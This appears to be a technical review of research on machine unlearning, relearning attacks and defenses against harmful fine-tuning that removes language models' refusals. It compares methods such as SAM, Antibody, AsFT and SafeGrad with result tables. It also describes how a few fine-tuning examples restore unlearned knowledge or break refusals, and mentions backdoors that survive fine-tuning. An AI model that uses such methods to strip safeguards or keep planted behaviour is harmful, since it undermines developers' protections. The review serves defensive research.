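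Lang and colleagues tested whether the optimizers had reached different solutions by mixing the weights of two unlearned models in varying proportions. Mixtures of the Adam and sign-based models behaved like the original models, but mixtures of the Adam and zeroth-order models did not, which suggests that zeroth-order training ends in a separate region of the loss landscape. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) reported that curves connecting unlearned models contain models with a smoother loss and more resistance to relearning. It attributes the improvement to averaging, which fits the gain from weight averaging in the 20-example attack.

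### Separate treatment for the two losses

Fan and colleagues perturb the weights only when computing the forget loss. *SAUL* (2026) uses two perturbed points, one where the retain loss is highest and one where the forgotten knowledge is easiest to recover. This is meant to keep wanted abilities stable under small weight changes while keeping unwanted ones suppressed. The paper cautions that this robustness alone does not imply resistance to recovery attacks.

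Making the forget side sharper can also be useful, depending on the goal. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2025) studied image classifiers made to forget particular training images. SAM normally keeps a network from memorizing noise. The paper proves for a simple two-layer network that this protection fails on the forget set when unlearning uses gradient ascent, so SAM overfits to those images about as much as ordinary training does. SAM still helped because it preserved accuracy on the other images with less weight on the retain loss.

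Tang and Khanna's method, Sharp MinMax, splits the network in two. It trains one part with SAM on the retained images and trains the other to increase sharpness on the images to forget. This removed the images more completely than the alternatives did. But Tang and Khanna measured whether an observer could tell that an image had been in the training set, not whether further training could bring it back. Their result therefore does not contradict the argument that a flat forget loss helps prevent relearning.

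SAM has been more effective against relearning in image-and-text models. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (Fang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tries to make models forget object hallucinations, which are descriptions of things that are not in the picture. Its method, SARE, applies SAM to a forget loss that is the negative of the prediction loss. This removes the mismatch in NPO+SAM between the forget loss and the attacker's loss.

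The researchers compared SARE with EFUF, an earlier method that uses the same kind of training data without SAM. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention an object missing from the image.

| Model | Original | EFUF | EFUF after 140 relearning examples | SARE | SARE after 140 relearning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 49.4% | 41.8% | 48.9% | 34.4% | 34.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl-7B | 69.6% | 43.6% | 59.1% | 37.3% | 45.8% |

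On LLaVA, relearning erased almost all of EFUF's improvement but almost none of SARE's. On mPLUG-Owl, SARE roughly halved the increase in hallucination. LoRA fine-tuning reversed more of the unlearning, raising SARE's hallucination rates to 37.9% and 47.2%. Hallucination also differs from hazardous knowledge as a target, because unlearning it removes a tendency rather than facts the model could recover.

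### A rival explanation based on dominant components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* that unlearning is fragile because of the directions in which it changes the model's internal activations. They recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the forget set and split them into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along those components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along the minor components were smaller but survived relearning better.

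Their theory treats the model as a linear function of its weights, which is reasonable only for small changes. If the activations have variance V along a component, the share of the unlearning change that an attacker reverses in T steps is about

1 − exp(−cVT)

where c is a constant. With c = 0.001, a component with a variance of 100 is 95% restored after 30 steps, while one with a variance of 1 is only 3% restored. By this formula, the minor component would also be 95% restored after 3,000 steps, so the difference is a delay. Xiao and colleagues add that minor components hold details specific to individual texts. Training on related texts should then give no consistent signal for restoring them, however long the attack lasts.

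Their defense, minor component unlearning, subtracts the average activation direction and the top few principal components before computing the forget loss, so training has to change the minor components. They combined it with MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of certain layers perpendicular to their original values, and with CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), an earlier method that removes dominant components from the unlearning gradient.

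To test recovery, they unlearned a set of facts, retrained the model on 80% of them for up to 100 passes, and measured accuracy on the other 20%. This is a much harder test than retraining for a single pass over 60 examples. It also separates recovery from new learning, because the retraining excludes the tested facts.

| Method | Cybersecurity accuracy after attack | Biology accuracy after attack |
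|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 57.6% | 64.0% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + SAM | 47.4% | 48.5% |
| MLP Breaking + minor components | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 28.5% | 31.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + minor components | 31.6% | 26.4% |

These results are more favorable to SAM than Xiao and colleagues suggest when they describe its benefits as limited and inconsistent. Without CIR, SAM reduced recovery more than their own method, minor component unlearning. With CIR, SAM did better than that method on cybersecurity but worse on biology. One of SAM's scores is doubtful because the paper lists identical figures for MLP Breaking + SAM on cybersecurity and on a third dataset about historical dates, probably through a copying error. Most of the improvement came from CIR, which also avoids dominant components,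 so the table is stronger evidence for the general explanation about dominant components than for the new method.

A control experiment also supports the explanation. With MLP Breaking and CIR in place, Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of dominant, middle or random components. Cybersecurity accuracy after the attack was 31.6% with the dominant components removed, 36.9% with the middle ones removed and 37.6% with random ones removed, so removing components helped only when they were the dominant ones.

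The rival account also turns out to involve curvature. In the same paper's analysis of CIR, the part of an unlearning change that remains after T steps of plain gradient descent is

(1 − ηλ)ᵀ

where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature of the attacker's loss in that direction, measured around the original weights. Unlearning therefore lasts longest when it moves the model along directions in which the attacker's loss is nearly flat. SAM instead tries to flatten the forget loss around the weights where unlearning ends. The two aims are compatible, which may be why adding SAM to CIR sometimes helped. Like the formula for principal components, this one assumes small steps and plain gradient descent, and an attacker who uses Adam could move faster along the flat directions than it predicts.

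## Do flat minima preserve safety through harmless fine-tuning?

Flat minima help language models keep their general abilities through later fine-tuning, but the evidence that they preserve refusals is weaker. In the most direct safety test, a variant of SAM reduced unsafe answers in eleven of twelve comparisons, though the models still answered 19% to 78% of harmful requests. LoRA did better in all twelve. Rehearsing refusals during fine-tuning has also worked better than seeking flatness.

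### The argument from forgetting

A network that learns a new task often gets worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Safety loss during harmless fine-tuning could be an example. Nobody trains the model to answer harmful requests, but the updates that teach it a customer's task also disturb the weights behind its refusals.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the earlier expansion of the loss to explain why flatness should help. After long training, the gradient of the old loss is close to zero. If fine-tuning then changes the weights by Δ, the old loss rises by about

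½ ‖Δ‖² κ, where κ = ΔᵀHΔ / ‖Δ‖²

Here H is the Hessian of the old loss, and κ is its curvature in the direction that fine-tuning moves the weights. If the weights move a distance of 2 and the curvature is 0.1, the old loss rises by 0.2. Halving the curvature cuts the rise to 0.1, while halving the distance cuts it to 0.05.

When the formula is applied to safety, the old loss is the alignment loss. Watts and colleagues point out that a developer rarely knows in advance which direction fine-tuning will move the weights, and that the formula guarantees nothing if they move far.

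### Evidence from general abilities

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, reported an early link between flatness and forgetting in language models. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on Alpaca and then on one of two other datasets. The model's MMLU score fell from 40.5% to 33.5% with one dataset and to 23.3% with the other. The model that forgot more also had a sharper loss landscape by three measures.

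Three models are too few to establish a correlation, and one of the measures, surface curvature, rose by less than 2% from the best model to the worst. The researchers also measured sharpness after the forgetting had happened, so the forgetting could have caused the sharpness rather than the reverse.

They then used SAM for the second round of fine-tuning. The table gives average scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

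| Model and second dataset | Before | After ordinary training | After SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, ShareGPT | 51.9% | 45.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama2-7B, Open-Platypus | 51.9% | 45.2% | 52.2% |
| Llama2-7B, MetaMathQA | 51.9% | 45.1% | 48.9% |
| Llama2-13B, Open-Platypus | 61.5% | 52.2% | 62.0% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, Open-Platypus | 31.7% | 31.9% | 31.6% |

SAM prevented nearly all the forgetting in three of the four cases where any occurred. But to keep the total compute equal, Li, Fang and colleagues gave SAM one pass over the data and ordinary training two, so the ordinary models had twice as many updates in which to move away from their starting point. SAM also flattened the loss on the new dataset, whereas the forgetting argument depends on a flat loss on the old one.

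Watts and colleagues did flatten the old loss by changing how they pretrained models of 20 million to 150 million weights. They tried SAM, higher peak learning rates, and shorter annealing, the final phase in which the learning rate falls. A higher learning rate can favor flatness because it makes training unstable in steep valleys.

They compared models that had reached the same loss on the fine-tuning data, so no model could look better just by learning less. In their main test, they fine-tuned a 60-million-parameter model to write code after pretraining on 192 billion tokens. Fine-tuning raised its pretraining loss by 0.1 if it had been trained with SAM and by 0.5 if it had been trained with AdamW, so SAM reduced forgetting by 80%. Higher learning rates and shorter annealing also reduced forgetting, even at settings that made the model slightly worse before fine-tuning.

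To limit the extra compute SAM requires, the researchers also tried a short SAM phase on a larger model, OLMo-2-1B. The model had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and they trained it on 50 billion more with either SAM or AdamW. The two versions then scored 42.9 and 43.2 on ten benchmarks. After fine-tuning on MetaMath, a set of math problems, the SAM version lost 31% less of its benchmark performance than the AdamW version. The reduction was 22% on a second math dataset and 35% on general instructions, but SAM did not help on a dataset about music.

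The SAM version also lost 40% less performance when the researchers compressed its weights to four bits. About four fifths of that advantage came from one benchmark, GSM8K, so it may not reflect a general gain in robustness.

These experiments measured capabilities, not refusals. Developers normally add refusals after pretraining, so a flat pretraining loss does not guarantee a flat alignment loss. Refusals may also be more fragile than other abilities, so a weight change small enough to spare most abilities could still remove them. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, added random noise to a model's weights and found that safety disappeared at a standard deviation of 0.004, while usefulness declined only slowly.

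### A direct test on refusals

Guo and colleagues tested safety directly, using ASAM, the version of SAM that scales its radius to the size of the weights. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on harmless Alpaca examples with ordinary full training, ASAM or LoRA. Some models had first received extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. The table gives the ASR after fine-tuning.

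| Model | Extra safety examples | Ordinary, 100 samples | ASAM, 100 samples | LoRA, 100 samples | Ordinary, 5,000 samples | ASAM, 5,000 samples | LoRA, 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | none | 75.4% | 63.3% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 68.5% | 44.8% |
| Llama | 256 | 85.7% | 77.6% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 67.3% | 58.8% |
| Llama | 10,000 | 59.6% | 42.1% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 49.4% | 31.2% |
| Qwen | none | 63.6% | 32.7% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 60.3% | 9.1% |
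| Qwen | 256 | 72.4% | 18.7% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 52.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen | 10,000 | 67.5% | 24.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 34.2% | 16.7% |

With 100 fine-tuning samples, ASAM lowered the ASR by an average of 43 points on Qwen and 13 on Llama. With 5,000 samples, the average reductions were 13 points on Qwen and 9 on Llama. Guo and colleagues conclude that the protection weakens with longer fine-tuning. That is clear for Qwen, but ASAM's advantage held steady at about 18 points for the Llama model with the most safety training.

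ASAM did worse than ordinary training only on Qwen without extra safety training, after 5,000 samples. The 2.4-point difference is too small to mean much. The test has 330 prompts, so a rate near 60% has a margin of error of about five points from the choice of prompts alone. Each figure is also an average over only two random seeds.

The training settings differed too. Ordinary training and ASAM both used a learning rate of 0.00005, but ordinary training used batches of 20 and ASAM used batches of 10. Over five passes through 100 samples, ordinary training made 25 updates and ASAM made 50. Since smaller batches generally damage safety more, the comparison may understate ASAM's benefit. LoRA used a learning rate of 0.0002 and batches of 32, so it made about 20 updates. The ASAM results also cover only one radius, 0.05, which may not be the best.

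Unlike Watts and colleagues, Guo and colleagues did not compare the models at equal success on the new task, so LoRA could have preserved safety partly by learning less from Alpaca. It did change the model less in other ways. For Llama with the most safety training, MMLU started at 63.1%. After 5,000 samples, it was 27.6% with ordinary training, 35.8% with ASAM and 63.2% with LoRA. ASAM preserved more of the MMLU score than ordinary training in all twelve comparisons, consistent with the earlier results on capabilities.

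ASAM flattened the loss on the new data, as in the experiments by Li, Fang and colleagues. A closer test of the forgetting argument would use SAM during safety alignment and ordinary training afterwards. The tests of Vaccine on clean data are close to this design, but in the later tests even the undefended Llama-2 models stayed largely safe, so there was little damage for Vaccine to prevent.

It is also unclear whether the models had forgotten how to refuse. Guo and colleagues found that training on ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0% after the 100-sample fine-tuning, and that 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 samples. For the Llama model with the most safety training, starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% without any further training. Both results suggest that fine-tuning had mostly stopped the models from using an ability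 they still had, though the prefix result is weaker evidence because an opening apology makes a refusal likely in almost any chat model.

### Smaller steps and averaged weights

The forgetting argument implies that moving the weights less should help preserve safety even if the loss stays sharp. Kim and colleagues tested this by tuning the learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data, and by averaging weights during training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two harmless instruction datasets and measured usefulness on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored from 1 to 10.

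They compared these approaches with three methods from continual learning, which studies how to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. One penalizes large weight changes. Rehearsal mixes safety examples into the training data. A-GEM computes a gradient on safety examples and removes the part of each update that would raise the safety loss.

| Method | Uses safety data | Dolly ASR | Dolly MT-Bench | Alpaca ASR | Alpaca MT-Bench |
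|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | no | 16.0% | 4.46 | 18.5% | 4.98 |
| Tuned settings | no | 4.6% | 4.89 | 8.1% | 4.67 |
| Weight averaging | no | 2.7% | 4.33 | 3.1% | 5.38 |
| Penalty on weight changes | no | 14.4% | 3.81 | 18.5% | 4.13 |
| Rehearsal | yes | 4.8% | 4.30 | 9.8% | 4.97 |
| A-GEM | yes | 0.6% | 3.81 | 2.3% | 4.16 |

Better settings alone removed more than half of the unsafe answers, and weight averaging removed more than four fifths, both without any safety data. These attack success rates come from keyword matching, which counts an answer as safe if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot" or "illegal", so a harmful answer that uses the word "illegal" would count as safe. On WildJailbreak, a set of prompts that disguise harmful requests, a language-model judge rated 37.3% of answers unsafe with weight averaging, compared with 57.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

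It is hard to tell how the averaging works. Kim and colleagues give the rule as

average ← η × average + (1 − η) × current weights

where η is the weight on the old average. They give η as 0.1 in the description of the experiments, but their best results match those listed for 0.25. With η = 0.25, the original model's share of the average after ten steps is 0.25¹⁰, or less than one part in a million. The average would then be almost identical to the latest weights. If training instead restarted from the average at each step, the rule would amount to lowering the learning rate by a quarter. Neither version seems likely to cut the ASR from 16.0% to 2.7%, so the actual procedure probably mixes in the original weights more directly.

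The penalty on weight changes hardly helped, which suggests that the damage does not depend only on how far the weights move. The choice of data also matters. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, it gave no unsafe answers, and with 50,000 examples the ASR was 0.2%.

One explanation is that datasets push the weights in different directions. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked weights during harmless fine-tuning and found that safety declined as the model drifted toward "danger directions" in weight space. This drift accumulated over training, which would explain why a method that makes each step safer can work for 100 examples but become less effective over 5,000.

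### Continual learning with and without safety data

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, ran a broader comparison of continual-learning methods. They first trained Llama2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with detailed refusals and half harmless requests that merely sound harmful. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on harmless math problems, film reviews or programming tasks. The methods protect the model in different ways:

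- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for safety.
- Learning without forgetting (LwF) keeps the model's last hidden states on the customer's data close to those of the aligned model.
- Dark experience replay (DER) stores some safety prompts along with the aligned model's output scores, and trains the new model to reproduce those scores.
- MagMax combines the weight changes from safety training and the customer's task after both are complete.

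| Method | ASR, math | ASR, reviews | ASR, programming | Math problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% |
| DER | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 22.6% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 22.8% |

The ASR of 66.0% after ordinary LoRA training on math is a reason not to rely on LoRA alone. Guo and colleagues found much lower rates for LoRA on most of their models, but they used different base models, data and judges. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that researchers usually run such experiments only once, with fixed settings, which makes comparisons across studies uncertain.

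EWC comes closest to applying the forgetting argument directly. It adds this penalty to the customer's loss:

½λ × sum over all weights of F_i (w_i − w_i,safe)²

F_i estimates how sharply the safety loss curves along weight i, and w_i,safe is the weight's value after safety alignment. SAM is designed to remove steep directions, while EWC leaves them in place and discourages movement along them. Watts and colleagues found that combining the two preserves pretraining abilities better than using either alone, but they did not test refusals.

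On math, EWC was the least effective of these methods at preserving safety. It treats each weight separately, so it misses steep directions that involve combinations of weights. It also measures curvature only at the starting point. A stronger penalty might have helped, but EWC had already cut the share of programming problems solved from 20.7% to 8.5%.

DER and A-GEM gave the most consistent protection. Both use a small number of safety examples during the customer's fine-tuning. For the math task, this was 250 examples, or 5% of the customer's data. However, these methods may make the model refuse too much. In a separate experiment where 10% of the customer's data was harmful, the model trained on math with DER refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that sounded suspicious, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for ordinary training.

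LwF needs no safety examples during fine-tuning, but it is less robust than DER to a malicious customer. When the harmful share of the math data rose from 10% to 20%, the attack success rate rose from 2.7% to 55.6% with LwF and from 2.3% to 3.5% with DER.

How well rehearsal works may also depend on how the refusals are written. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that adding safety examples does not reliably preserve safety across models. It attributes part of the problem to formulaic refusals, which models learn easily but lose during harmless fine-tuning. The detailed refusals used by Alssum and colleagues may partly explain why rehearsal worked so well in their tests.

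### Measuring change in predictions instead of weights

LwF and DER both keep the model's outputs or internal states close to those of the aligned model without restricting how far the weights move. A rival account of forgetting suggests why this might work better than limiting weight changes. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting in both. The size of the weight change did not predict it consistently.

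The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, a measure of how much their predictions differ, computed on prompts from the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training because it trains the model on answers it already gives with some probability, so its predictions shift less. In the image experiment, supervised training on the correct answers closest to the original model's predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues tested general abilities, not refusals.

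This account is compatible with the argument about flatness. For a small weight change Δ, the KL divergence is approximately

½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F is the Fisher matrix, which describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in each direction. The expression has the same form as the rise in the old loss, with F in place of H. Both depend on distance and curvature together, so neither implies that distance alone should predict forgetting. The practical difference is that a provider can measure the KL divergence on a customer's own prompts as training proceeds, without knowing the curvature of the alignment loss.

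### Could flatness preserve dangerous knowledge too?

SAM does not distinguish good behavior from bad. If it makes pretrained knowledge harder to lose, that could include knowledge of how to build weapons, which would then be harder to remove through safety alignment or unlearning. This is an inference from the forgetting results, since none of the language-model experiments above tested it.

Evidence from other kinds of networks is mixed. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) shows that flatness-seeking training can also help deliberately planted bad behavior survive later fine-tuning. But Tang and Khanna found that training image classifiers with SAM from the start could make it easier to get them to forget particular images, though this is a narrower goal than removing a whole area of knowledge.

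The SAM models trained by Watts and colleagues also reached the same loss on new tasks as the AdamW models while forgetting less, so a flat model can still learn and could presumably learn to refuse. The risk is greater for unlearning, which has to remove the old knowledge itself. To test this, researchers could pretrain two models on the same data, one with SAM and one without, unlearn the same hazardous material from both, and compare how much each retains and how quickly it relearns what was removed.

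## What can a provider do while it runs a customer's fine-tuning?

A provider that runs a customer's fine-tuning can change how much each example affects the model, limit how the weights move, and repair the weights before anyone uses them. Antibody, which combines a flat harmful loss with a filter on the customer's data, kept harmful scores near 1% in most of its tests, even when a quarter of the data was harmful. The other methods in this section constrain or disturb the customer's update, and none depends mainly on flatness.

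### What control over training allows

Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, a provider can still act during and after the customer's training. It can set the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, compare the model with the original aligned version at every step, and mix in its own safety examples. If the customer can use the finished model only through the provider's interface, they cannot train the protection away afterwards.

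The tests again mix harmful examples into about 1,000 customer examples, usually at 5% to 25%. Most defenses also assume the provider has some safety data of its own.

Lisa, a common baseline, alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety examples. It adds a penalty that keeps the weights from moving far between the two.

### Antibody's alignment stage

Antibody begins before any customer arrives. Among the weights where the harmful loss is flattest, it looks for those with the lowest alignment loss. In practice, Nguyen and colleagues combine two gradients at each step. Let a be the gradient of the alignment loss and s the gradient of harmful sharpness. The update follows

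a + λs, where λ = max(0, 5 − aᵀs / ‖s‖²)

The weight λ is just large enough for the update to reduce sharpness at a required rate. If s = (1, 0) and the alignment gradient is a = (2, 3), the alignment gradient provides 2 of the required 5 units of progress, so λ = 3 and the combined gradient is (5, 3). If a = (6, 3), ordinary safety training already reduces sharpness fast enough, so λ is zero. When the two gradients are perpendicular, λ is 5, the constant used in Booster's original tests.

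The full objective for this stage adds a third term:

minimize over w: L_align(w) + λ × harmful sharpness(w) + 0.05 × L_refusal(w − ρu)

Here u is the direction of the harmful gradient, ρ is 0.1, and L_refusal is the loss on generic refusals such as "I cannot fulfill your request." The term trains the model to keep refusing after one simulated harmful step, so it also flattens a kind of alignment loss in the direction an attacker would take.

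### Antibody's fine-tuning stage

During the customer's training, Antibody uses the model's own tendency to refuse as a filter. For each example, it compares the probability of the customer's answer with that of a generic refusal:

r = ln(p(answer | prompt) / p(refusal | prompt))

An aligned model should find a refusal relatively likely for a harmful prompt and very unlikely for a math problem, so harmful examples should have lower scores. The algorithm turns the scores in each batch into degrees of influence that add up to one:

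influence of example i = exp(rᵢ / τ) / sum over the batch of exp(rⱼ / τ)

It then multiplies each example's loss by that example's influence and minimizes the sum. With the temperature τ at 1, as in the experiments, scores of 4, 3 and −2 give influences of 73%, 27% and 0.2%. The harmful example has almost no influence, but the two legitimate examples also count unequally. The derivation assumes that answers have similar lengths. A long answer usually has a lower total probability than a short one, so the formula could give less influence to customers' longer examples.

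The algorithm recalculates the scores at every step. As the model learns the task, legitimate answers become more likely and their scores rise. Harmful examples could also gain influence if the model began to drift, so Nguyen and colleagues added the refusal term to the alignment stage.

### How well Antibody works and why

The main tests used Llama-2-7B and GSM8K math problems. Without a defense, the harmful score reached 27.9% when a quarter of the data was harmful, and accuracy averaged 11.3%.

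| Harmful share of customer's data | Harmful score, Lisa | Harmful score, Antibody | Math accuracy, Lisa | Math accuracy, Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95% | 0.95% | 9.97% | 15.83% |
| 5% | 3.05% | 1.14% | 9.57% | 14.57% |
| 10% | 3.82% | 0.95% | 9.60% | 15.40% |
| 15% | 4.62% | 1.14% | 8.90% | 15.40% |
| 20% | 5.86% | 1.24% | 9.23% | 15.07% |
| 25% | 8.16% | 1.29% | 9.20% | 14.37% |

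With 20% harmful data, Antibody's score was also below 2% on film reviews and news topics with Llama-2-7B, and below 1% on all three tasks with Qwen-2-7B. It was 11.3% on film reviews with Gemma-2-9B.

Antibody did much worse when the customer's task was AlpacaEval, the set of open-ended instructions. Its harmful score was 24.2%, compared with 39.5% for ordinary training and 11.4% for Lisa. Training ran for 100 passes over the data instead of 20, which may explain part of the result. Harmful requests also look more like open-ended instructions than like math problems or film reviews, so they may be harder to filter out here.

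Nguyen and colleagues added Antibody's parts one at a time, using GSM8K with 20% harmful data:

| Training | Harmful score | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.94% | 10.90% |
| + flat harmful loss | 13.02% | 16.00% |
| + filter during fine-tuning | 4.44% | 13.83% |
| + refusal term in alignment | 1.24% | 15.07% |

Flattening removed 46% of the harmful answers, the filter removed 66% of those that remained, and the refusal term removed 72% of the rest. The whole gain in accuracy came from flattening, and the filter reversed part of it. The experiment did not test the filter without flattening, so it does not show how well the filter would work on an ordinary aligned model.

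The refusal term depends on the filter. Adding it to Booster, which has no filter, lowered the harmful score from 9.1% to 5.3% with 1,000 customer examples but raised it from 44.5% to 48.5% with 2,500.

The evidence for the adjustable λ is mixed. In the table, flattening with this weight scored 13.0%, worse than Booster's 9.1% with a constant weight in the same setting. But in a separate comparison on news topics, switching Booster to the adjustable weight cut its score from 15.9% to 9.0%.

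Safety alignment took 5.8 hours with Antibody and 1.0 hour with ordinary training, but the provider does it only once. Each customer's fine-tuning job took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26, which is about 77% longer, though Nguyen and colleagues call this overhead marginal.

### Penalizing movement away from the alignment direction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, restrict where the customer's training can move the weights. They start from the difference between an aligned model and its unaligned base version:

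d = w_aligned − w_base

They then split the customer's weight change Δ into a part along d and a perpendicular part Δ⊥, and penalize only the perpendicular part:

minimize L_task + λ‖Δ⊥‖²

Yang and colleagues base their argument on what they call a "narrow safety basin". Earlier work had found that an aligned model stays safe under random weight changes up to some limit and then quickly becomes unsafe. Yang and colleagues measured how far they could move the weights of three models in particular directions before this happened. Llama-2 stayed safe up to a move of 0.129 along d but only 0.010 along a direction taken from harmful fine-tuning. The gap was larger for Qwen-2 (0.659 and 0.015) and Gemma-2 (0.307 and 0.005).

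That contrast is partly built in, since harmful fine-tuning follows a direction that makes the model unsafe. It also does not show that other directions perpendicular to d are dangerous. The harmful directions averaged 89.96 degrees from d, and random directions were at 89.5 degrees. With so many weights, almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to d. If d is a single direction, the penalty therefore covers almost everything the customer's data could teach the model.

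Yang and colleagues tried penalizing movement along d instead, and the harmful score stayed high. But a penalty on one direction among millions hardly restricts training. A better control would penalize all weight changes equally, which would show whether the alignment direction matters.

In the AsFT paper's tests, the method reduced the harmful score without lowering accuracy. On news topics, the score averaged 4.1% as the share of harmful data varied from 0% to 20%, compared with 21.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy was slightly higher. On GSM8K with 10% harmful data, AsFT cut the score from 56.0% to 14.4% and raised accuracy from 23.8% to 26.0%.

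*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) later re-tested AsFT and found a larger loss of task accuracy. It fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-4B on data that was up to 50% harmful. On film reviews, AsFT's harmful score hardly changed as the harmful share rose, and accuracy was about 95%. On GSM8K, AsFT kept harm low only by preventing the model from learning the task, and accuracy was near 15%. This is what one would expect from a penalty on nearly all changes to the weights.

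AsFT also needs the weights of the unaligned base model, which a provider normally has for its own models. For cases where those weights are unavailable, Yang and colleagues tested a version that estimates a harmful direction from harmful data. It averaged 9.0% on news topics with 10% harmful data, compared with 14.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

### Removing the conflict with safety

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, change the customer's gradient only when it would damage safety. At each step, they compute a gradient c on the customer's data and a gradient a on safety data. If cᵀa is negative, a step that helps the customer's task would raise the safety loss, so they remove the conflicting part:

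c′ = c − (cᵀa / ‖a‖²) a

SafeGrad then updates the model using c′ + a. A-GEM makes a similar correction, but SafeGrad also trains on the safety data at every step. Its safety loss is the KL divergence from the original aligned model on harmful prompts, so the customer's model learns to match the original's full output distribution, not only the words of a refusal.

The two gradients conflicted more as the share of harmful data grew. Their cosine similarity was 0.02 with harmless data, −0.05 with 25% harmful data and −0.16 with purely harmful data. These values are small. At −0.05, the correction removes a component only 5% as long as the customer's gradient. Removing it could still matter if it pointed the same way at every step, but the added safety training may well have a larger effect.

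The choice of safety loss mattered. With only ten safety examples, the harmful score was 4.6% with the KL loss and 31.5% with ordinary training on refusals. The paper's main comparisons do not include the KL loss without the gradient correction, so they do not separate the effect of the loss from that of the correction. Yi and colleagues also used AdamW, which rescales each weight's update after the correction, so the final step may not be perpendicular to the safety gradient.

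When Gemma-3-4B was fine-tuned on film reviews, SafeGrad kept the harmful score between 3.3% and 4.4% as the harmful share of the data rose from 5% to 25%, while the score under ordinary fine-tuning rose from 34.9% to about 54%. SafeGrad's accuracy averaged 93.7%, compared with 94.3% for ordinary fine-tuning, and it was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on math problems. *Beyond Average Safety* re-tested SafeGrad and found it less stable, with a harmful score that rose from 0.377 at 5% harmful data to 0.445 at 50%.

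### Perturbing the model after fine-tuning

A provider can also repair the model after the customer's training has damaged it. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) first added random noise to the weights of a model that had undergone harmful fine-tuning. Enough noise made the answers less harmful, but it also ruined the model's accuracy on math problems.

They then computed a more precise disturbance. If h is the harmful loss and L_task is the loss on the customer's data, their objective is

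maximize over w and ε: λ[h(w + ε) − h(w)] − L_task(w), with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

For fixed weights, the approximate solution for ε points straight up the harmful loss:

ε = ρ ∇h / ‖∇h‖

SAM removes this kind of perturbation after using it to compute a gradient, whereas Panacea permanently adds the last one to the finished model. For a small ρ, the term in brackets is about ρ‖∇h‖, which is almost the same quantity that Booster and Antibody try to reduce. Panacea increases it because a small perturbation can raise the harmful loss more when that loss is steep.

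Nearly all of Panacea's benefit came from its final correction. On GSM8K with 10% harmful data, the harmful score was 45.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, 44.3% with Panacea before the correction, and 20.1% after it. Accuracy rose from 16.0% to 16.7%. On news topics, Panacea lowered the harmful score from 54.3% to 44.5% and accuracy from 83.5% to 81.1%. A stronger setting (λ = 0.01) reduced the GSM8K harmful score to 5.3% but also reduced accuracy to 8.7%.

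### Probing hidden states during fine-tuning

Safety-aware probing (SAP) shifts the model's hidden states while it learns the customer's task. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, use harmful prompts that each have a safe and a harmful answer. Each training step works as follows:

1. The algorithm finds a small weight change δ that makes harmful answers more likely and safe answers less likely.
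2. It computes a shift V to the hidden states in layers 11 to 20. The shift should increase L_task(w + δ, V) − L_task(w, V), so that becoming more harmful would make the model worse at the customer's task.
3. It computes the customer's gradient with V in place, updates the weights and discards V.

Like SAM, the procedure perturbs the model and then computes the gradient. It does this to change which update direction looks best for the customer's task, rather than to find a flat region.

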